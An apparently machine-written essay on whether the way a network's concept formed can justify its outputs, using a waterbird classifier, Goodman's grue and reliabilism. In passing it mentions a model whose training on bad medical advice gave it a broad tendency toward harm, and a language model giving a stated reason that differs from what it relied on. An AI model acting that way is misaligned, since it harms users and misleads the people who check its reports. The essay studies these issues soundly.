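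Even with a share of 43.4 per cent, the correct answer was more probable than the error the model had learned to predict, with about 65 per cent of the probability divided between the two. Its share fell below 50 per cent only because other possible errors also received some probability, which may reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. The random and one-digit versions also used different problems, so the models may have differed in skill. A predictable error also takes less space to store, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of predictability and compression. Architecture may matter too, since an older design of about the same size as the smallest of these models had a share of only 51.2 per cent against random errors.

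These experiments use artificial maths problems, but Krestnikov also tested consistent errors on Wikipedia text. In half of the training text, he replaced names according to a fixed scheme, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of cases. In ordinary text, a false claim may be harder to keep consistent because it can conflict with many other statements. When Krestnikov added chained verification to the maths problems, the correct answer beat the consistent error more often, but he did not measure the share.

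The frequency of the false rule also matters. When 60 per cent of the maths solutions followed it, the models preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 80 per cent did, the models preferred the false answer in 90 per cent.

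## Whether knowing how a concept formed can justify an output

As Krestnikov's experiments show, a tendency to favour compact patterns doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs are true. But if we know how one particular concept formed, we might still be able to defend one particular output that relies on it. The best argument for this has five premises:

1. The concept formed because it shortened the description of the training data.
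2. Concepts that form this way track regularities in the data.
3. The regularity holds for the present case.
4. The regularity concerns the subject of the output, and not merely how people write about that subject.
5. The output relies on the concept.

If all five premises are true, we have a reason to accept the output, although the reason is only as strong as the regularity. Even if we are 90 per cent confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, we can be only about 59 per cent confident of all five.

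### Two ways to recognise a waterbird

Suppose two classifiers sort photographs into waterbirds and land birds. One relies on webbed feet and the other on water in the background. Half of the training photographs show waterbirds. The feet classifier detects webbed feet in 95 per cent of waterbird photographs and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of land bird photographs. The background classifier detects water at the same two rates.

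Each label takes 1 bit without either feature and about 0.29 bits with one of them, so either feature saves about 7,100 bits over 10,000 labels. If each concept takes 3,000 bits to state, using either one shortens the total code by about 4,100 bits. The description-length account then explains both concepts equally well.

Suppose we use both classifiers at a park pond, where every photograph shows water and half of the birds are land birds. The background classifier labels every bird a waterbird, so it is right half the time. When the feet classifier outputs "waterbird", it is right 95 per cent of the time. Both output "waterbird" for a duck, but only the feet classifier's output is evidence about the bird.

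The account of how the concepts formed cannot favour either output, because it is the same for both, down to the number of bits. If it could justify an output by itself, it would justify calling the same pigeon both a waterbird and a land bird. The outputs differ in whether the regularity behind each one holds in the present case (premise 3). At the pond, webbed feet still indicate a waterbird, but water no longer does.

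We have good reason to expect this difference, because a bird takes its feet wherever it goes, while the background depends on where someone photographed the bird. But we know this from knowing about birds and photographers, and there are exceptions. Herons are waterbirds with mostly unwebbed toes, and a swimming duck's feet are under water.

A fuller account of how the concept formed would help justify the output if it covered how varied the training data was. Detecting water would have saved only about 0.45 bits per label if a fifth of the training photographs had come from places like the pond, and about 0.23 bits if half had. The latter saving comes to 2,300 bits in total, which is fewer than it takes to state the concept. A concept that saves more bits than it takes to state, on data this varied, is more likely to work at another pond. The evidence for premise 3 then comes from which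 places the data covered.

### From a saving to a regularity

To show that a concept formed *because* it saved bits (premise 1), we need to know that the network would not have formed it otherwise. Marty and colleagues came closest to this when they used code lengths from separate training runs to predict which feature a network would use. A more direct test would change the training data so that the concept no longer saves bits, then retrain the network with everything else unchanged. If the concept still forms, something else must explain it, such as the size of the weights or the course of gradient descent. This test is practical for small networks but takes a great deal of compute for large language models.

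Inferring a regularity from a saving (premise 2) is much safer. Suppose *n* labels are coin tosses and we choose a code before seeing them. If no label string's code is the beginning of another's, at most 2^(n−k) of the 2^n possible strings can have a code of *n* − *k* bits or fewer. The chance of saving at least *k* bits by luck is therefore at most 2^(−k). This is less than one in a million for 20 bits, and far too small for luck to explain a saving of 4,100 bits.

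In the philosopher Wesley Salmon's model of explanation, we explain why something has a property by dividing the class it belongs to into groups in which the property has different probabilities, until further division no longer changes those probabilities. Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proves that the divisions at the core of this model are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. If networks approximate such statistics, as the information bottleneck theory holds, we can explain their representations in Salmon's sense.

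We can work out these groups for a classifier that uses both features, if the two detectors make their mistakes independently.

| Webbed feet detected | Water detected | Chance of a waterbird in training | Chance of a waterbird at the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.7% | 95% |
| Yes | No | 50% | does not occur |
| No | Yes | 50% | 5% |
| No | No | 0.3% | does not occur |

The minimal sufficient statistic merges the two middle rows because they give the same probability in training, so it groups a duck on a lawn with a pigeon by a pond. This is the right summary of the training data, but at the pond it gives the pigeon a 50 per cent chance of being a waterbird when the true figure is 5 per cent.

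Räz describes explanations of this kind as general, mathematical and "subcausal". We can learn from them which differences between inputs matter to the label, but not what produces the connection between those differences and the label. We usually need to know what produces the connection to predict whether it will hold in a different place.

### Green, grue and water in the background

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, express the gap between training and new cases with two objectives. Ideally, we would choose the model M that minimises

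L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

Ideally, we would choose the model M that minimises L(D_future | M) + λL(M), where L(D_future | M) is the length of future data encoded using the model, L(M) is the length of the model's own description, and λ sets how much L(M) counts. With λ = 1, this sum is the length of a two-part code for future data. But we have only past data, so in practice we minimise L(D_past | M) + λL(M). A superficial correlation can shorten the description of past data without shortening that of future data. Giving simplicity more weight does not help against a cue such as water in the background of an image, which is both simple and common.

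The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past data alone cannot close this gap. Every emerald examined so far is green. Suppose we call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*.

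The two hypotheses give every past observation the same probability. The crossover formula therefore has a zero in its denominator, and no number of emeralds examined before *t* can decide between them. A comparison by description length then depends only on the length of each hypothesis.

"Green" seems shorter because English has a word for it. A language could instead have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, where "bleen" means blue if someone examines the stone before *t* and green if not. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and bleen otherwise". Scholz (2024) notes in *Conceptual Spaces* that simplicity does not solve the riddle, because a preference for simple concepts presupposes a vocabulary.

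Goodman answered that we rely on words such as "green" because they have a history of successful predictions. In 1969, W. V. Quine traced this success to evolution. We notice that green things resemble one another because noticing it helped our ancestors survive, while noticing grue things gave them no advantage. Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that this gives us some justification for trusting our sense of similarity, though further evidence can overturn that justification.

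Networks have no such ancestors. But if researchers kept ReLUs and similar components because these suit most real data, as Teney and colleagues suggest, then a similar kind of selection has shaped what is simple for a network. That selection, like evolution, could only favor what had already worked.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes a geometric criterion for natural properties. He represents objects as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, so that similar objects lie close together. On his account, a natural property is a convex region, meaning that everything between two of its members also belongs to it. Grue fails this test if we add time as a dimension. A green stone one day before *t* and a blue stone three days after *t* are both grue, but the point halfway between them, a blue-green stone one day after *t*, is not.

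Convexity is only a necessary condition, since "not black" is convex too. Scholz's deeper objection is that the criterion describes how people represent things, so the only justification it can provide for our inferences is that they have worked. Scholz argues that to explain why they work, we also need natural divisions in the world itself. In a network, training also produces the dimensions. If it produces one for the amount of water in a picture, "a lot of water" will be a convex region.

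*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025, preprint) builds on Gärdenfors's work and argues that we have to define the complexity of a model's assumptions together with the idea of direct measurement. This is appealing because it would restrict the choice of vocabulary. For example, an instrument can identify green without a clock but seems to need one to identify grue.

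These replies address strange predicates, but the trouble at the pond comes from an ordinary one. People notice water as easily as feet, and a camera records both. A small test at the pond is more useful than any of the criteria. A classifier that is right only half the time has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of labelling at least 18 out of 20 birds correctly. If a classifier passes, we have some reason to trust it there, whatever vocabulary we use to describe it.

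### Predictive features that people cannot see

Quine's reply justifies relying on similarities that people notice, but it doesn't show that other features are useless. Networks use features that people cannot see. For example, researchers made tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photograph. People saw no difference, but a network labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

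Buckner describes experiments from 2019 by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on altered pictures of this kind also did well on ordinary photographs. The invisible features must therefore carry information about the labels, which undermined many researchers' assumption that networks fooled by such pictures had fitted noise in their training data. Removing these features from the training data made networks harder to fool but also less accurate.

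Buckner argues that a predictive feature can still be an artefact, something the method of observation helps to create. A lens flare shows where the light was, but much of its appearance comes from the lens. When Buckner cycled through a particular forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. During that period, the aura was a perfect sign of riding through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

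A feature that people cannot perceive is not necessarily an artefact. Many animals have an additional type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on our purpose. Lens flares are often treated as artefacts, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in *Star Trek*.

Buckner proposes three ways to investigate a suspicious feature:

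- **Find its source.** Researchers traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to the step size of one operation and its interaction with the data, and could then reduce them.
- **Try different methods.** If networks with very different designs find the same feature, it is less likely to come from any one design.
- **Intervene.** Preventing the migraine aura with medication would change nothing in the forest, which suggests that the aura is not part of it.

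The search for a source shows that a feature's history can help us decide whether to trust it. But the useful history here is how the network's design affected the feature, since a feature might save many bits and still be an artefact of that design.

Comparing different networks would not expose the problem with the background classifier, because the water really is in the photographs and networks of any design could find it. Intervening can expose the problem if we change the right thing. Changing the feature is too strict a test here, since covering a duck's feet does not turn it into a land bird, and Buckner allows that some sciences may need a weaker test. But if we replace the duck with a pigeon and leave the pond as it is, the feet change but the background does not.

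### The subject or the record

Queloz and Beckmann use the history of astronomy to explain why a regularity may concern the wrong subject (premise 4). Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by inventing abbreviations for common terms. Both would have compressed the same data, but only Kepler's laws help us predict where Venus will be. The stenographer's abbreviations would help shorten other texts in the same notation.

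Queloz and Beckmann hold that to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes the subject more predictable and so allows compression, but other patterns allow it too. They therefore reject the idea that understanding simply is compression. For a language model, the question is whether a concept reflects the world that people write about, the structure of language, or only which words tend to occur together.

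Whether a concept concerns the right subject depends on what the output is about, so patterns in a notation aren't always superficial. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of discovering that we can define "and", "or" and "not" using only "not both". This discovery is important to someone studying logic itself, but it helps little with reasoning about everyday matters, because "A or B" becomes a much longer formula.

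The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a line break are both properties of text, so premise 4 is true of an output that relies on that count. Other cases are harder. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A concept that reflects this habit could support a correct answer about popular beliefs but would lead to a wrong answer about what an astronaut can see.

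To tell whether a concept tracks the facts or the usual way of writing about them, we need cases where the two differ, as in Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule.

### What this output depends on

Freiesleben's second condition is a good start for premise 5. But a network can use a concept in general without relying on it for the output we want to defend, so we have to alter the concept while the network processes that input.

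A single intervention can mislead us about which features an output depends on. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for webbed feet and 2 for water, and outputs "waterbird" when the total is above 1. A duck on a pond scores 4. If we remove either feature, 2 points remain and the output does not change, so neither feature seems to matter. The output changes only when we remove both, which shows that it depends on them.

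This example also shows that the fifth premise needs a stricter reading. The webbed feet contribute to the output for the duck, but the water alone would have been enough. This classifier outputs "waterbird" for every bird at the pond. An output there is informative only if the classifier would not have given it had the webbed feet been absent.

If premises 3, 4 and 5 are true and the regularity is strong enough, we have good reason to accept the output no matter how the concept formed. Premise 1 is useful mainly as evidence for premise 2, and we can often get better evidence of a regularity by testing the model on new examples. Knowing how the concept formed helps most when we can't run such tests and the training data were varied enough to make premise 3 plausible.

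### Whether origins matter

Some philosophers would object to looking for justification in how a concept formed. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery from the context of justification. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, describes this as the difference between how scientific theories actually develop and their rational reconstruction. A scientist may get an idea from a dream, but we judge it by the evidence. Similarly, we could defend the output "waterbird" by pointing to the bird's feet or to the classifier's record at the pond. The bits that the concept saved in training would be part of its history rather than evidence for the output.

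Philosophers disagree about how sharply the context of discovery differs from the context of justification. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that we cannot separate the two. *Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?* (2017) discusses Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the distinction is most useful for separating descriptions from evaluations. On that reading, how a concept formed is a descriptive fact, and we can still use it as evidence when we evaluate an output, as long as we defend the premises connecting that fact to the evaluation.

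Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies Reichenbach's distinction to networks whose workings nobody understands. In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from geometric measurements, and its predictions were correct about 78 per cent of the time. The mathematicians then identified the three measurements that contributed most to its accuracy, formed a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the corrected version with a proof that does not depend on the network.

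We could use the bird classifiers in the same way. If the output "waterbird" only prompts someone to look at the bird, it needs no justification of its own, and even the background classifier can be useful. But we do need a justification if we record the output as a fact without looking.

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, gives origins a much larger role. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. At the pond, the feet classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and the background classifier is right half the time. Someone who believes the feet classifier's "waterbird" can therefore be justified even if they know nothing about feet, bits or training.

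A well-known difficulty for reliabilism is how to describe the process whose reliability is being assessed. The background classifier is 95 per cent reliable if the process is "labelling photographs like those in training" and 50 per cent reliable if it is "labelling photographs from the pond". Choosing between these descriptions raises the question of premise 3 again.

The process that produces an output also differs from the process that produced the classifier. Goldman later argued that a learned method should itself come from a process that tends to yield reliable methods. On this view, training bears directly on whether an output is justified. A bias towards short descriptions may be part of such a process when new cases come from the same source as the training data, which is also the condition under which the Occam bound applies. At the pond, the same training process yielded one reliable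 method and one unreliable one.

Debunking arguments weaken a belief by explaining where it came from. If we learn that we would hold a belief whether or not it were true, we lose our reason for holding it, unless we have other evidence. This argument works against the background classifier's output at the pond, because the water and the training photographs fully explain that output, and it would have been the same for a pigeon. We cannot debunk the feet classifier's output this way, since a pigeon would usually have led to a different one.

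A debunked output can still be true, as when the classifier correctly labels the duck a waterbird. Nor is a concept necessarily untrustworthy because it formed for reasons other than truth. Training rewards a classifier for matching labels, and if the labels are right, a concept that matches them will usually lead to true outputs. Scholz considers a similar worry about human concepts, which evolved because they were useful. To debunk a concept, we have to show that what is useful differs from what is true in the cases we care about.

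### Reasons a user can examine

A good record may not satisfy someone who has to act on a single output and wants to know the reason for it. If the reason is "It has webbed feet", a user can check it by looking at the photograph. Most users could not check "The concept saved 7,100 bits in training", and it would give them no information about this particular bird.

Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people want such reasons because we often have to decide whom to trust before we have seen much of their work. We therefore look for signs of understanding, for example by asking someone to explain a principle, solve an unusual problem or say what would happen if conditions changed. This makes understanding that a person can demonstrate and teach especially valuable, which favours compact principles. Training a network for accurate prediction doesn't require its understanding to be demonstrable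 or teachable, and Queloz and Beckmann expect the result to be "opaque understanding", accurate but too complex to communicate.

These signs work because they are hard for people to produce without understanding the subject. They may be less informative about a language model, which can generate "because it has webbed feet" even when it relied on the water. We need to test the stated reason against what the network used, as we would premise 5.

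Sometimes no reason of this kind is available. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, uses "concept" in a stricter sense and doubts that current networks have any. He argues that they instead develop functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks but not in some task outside that set. For the background classifier, detecting water is a proxy for "waterbird" in photographs like those it was trained on, and the pond example falls outside that set.

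Researchers call a network's reliance on misleading cues the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. Boge uses the term "Actually Smart Hans Problem" for the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a feature that generalises well but that people have no concept for. In a 2020 competition, for example, the program AlphaFold2 predicted protein structures to within experimental accuracy in two-thirds of the test cases, and Boge worries that such success can outpace scientists' understanding.

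If we require reasons that a user can examine, we have to reject such outputs even when experiments keep confirming them. This requirement seems too strict for a protein structure that a laboratory can check, but more reasonable when a mistake would be serious and nobody can check the result in time. In another paper, Duede argues that trust in a deep-learning model differs from both trust in instruments and trust in experts, so we need a separate account of what justifies it.

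### Moral verdicts

We cannot test value judgements the way we test the label "waterbird". If a language model outputs that it is wrong to read a friend's diary without permission, it may be relying on a concept of betrayal that formed because it helps predict what people write about friendship. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest a similar origin for emotion concepts.

Knowing how a concept formed would help explain a model's moral verdict without showing that the verdict is right. If we trained one model on the writings of people who defended slavery and another on those of abolitionists, each would form concepts that help to predict its own writers' verdicts. Both sets of concepts could save the same number of bits. We could settle a disagreement between classifiers about the birds at a pond by examining the birds, but a labelled set of moral questions would only give us more people's verdicts.

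The main difficulty is whether the regularity concerns the right subject (premise 4). The model's concept may be good evidence that most writers condemn reading a friend's diary. Whether it is also evidence that doing so is wrong depends on what makes moral claims true. If a community's conventions make them true, evidence about what its members approve of is relevant. If moral truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, the texts are evidence only as far as their writers tend to be right about morality. We cannot decide between these views by studying a network.

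Simplicity does not help identify the right verdict either. "Never lie" is shorter than "never lie, except to protect someone from serious harm", but the exception may be correct. The experiments with bad medical advice also showed that a general tendency to cause harm can be easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Aristotle thought practical wisdom is hard to turn into rules, while people who have to teach and justify moral views keep looking for compact principles. Their need to communicate can explain why many moral principles are short, but it gives us no reason to think the shortest are true.

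To defend the verdict about the diary, we need moral reasons, such as that the friend expected privacy and did not consent. We can check whether these things are true and whether we would accept the same principle in other cases. If we would not, we can revise the principle or our judgement of the cases. Goodman thought that justification in general works this way, by adjusting standards and practice to each other. A model may draw our attention to a reason we had overlooked, and we can judge that reason without knowing how the model's concept formed.
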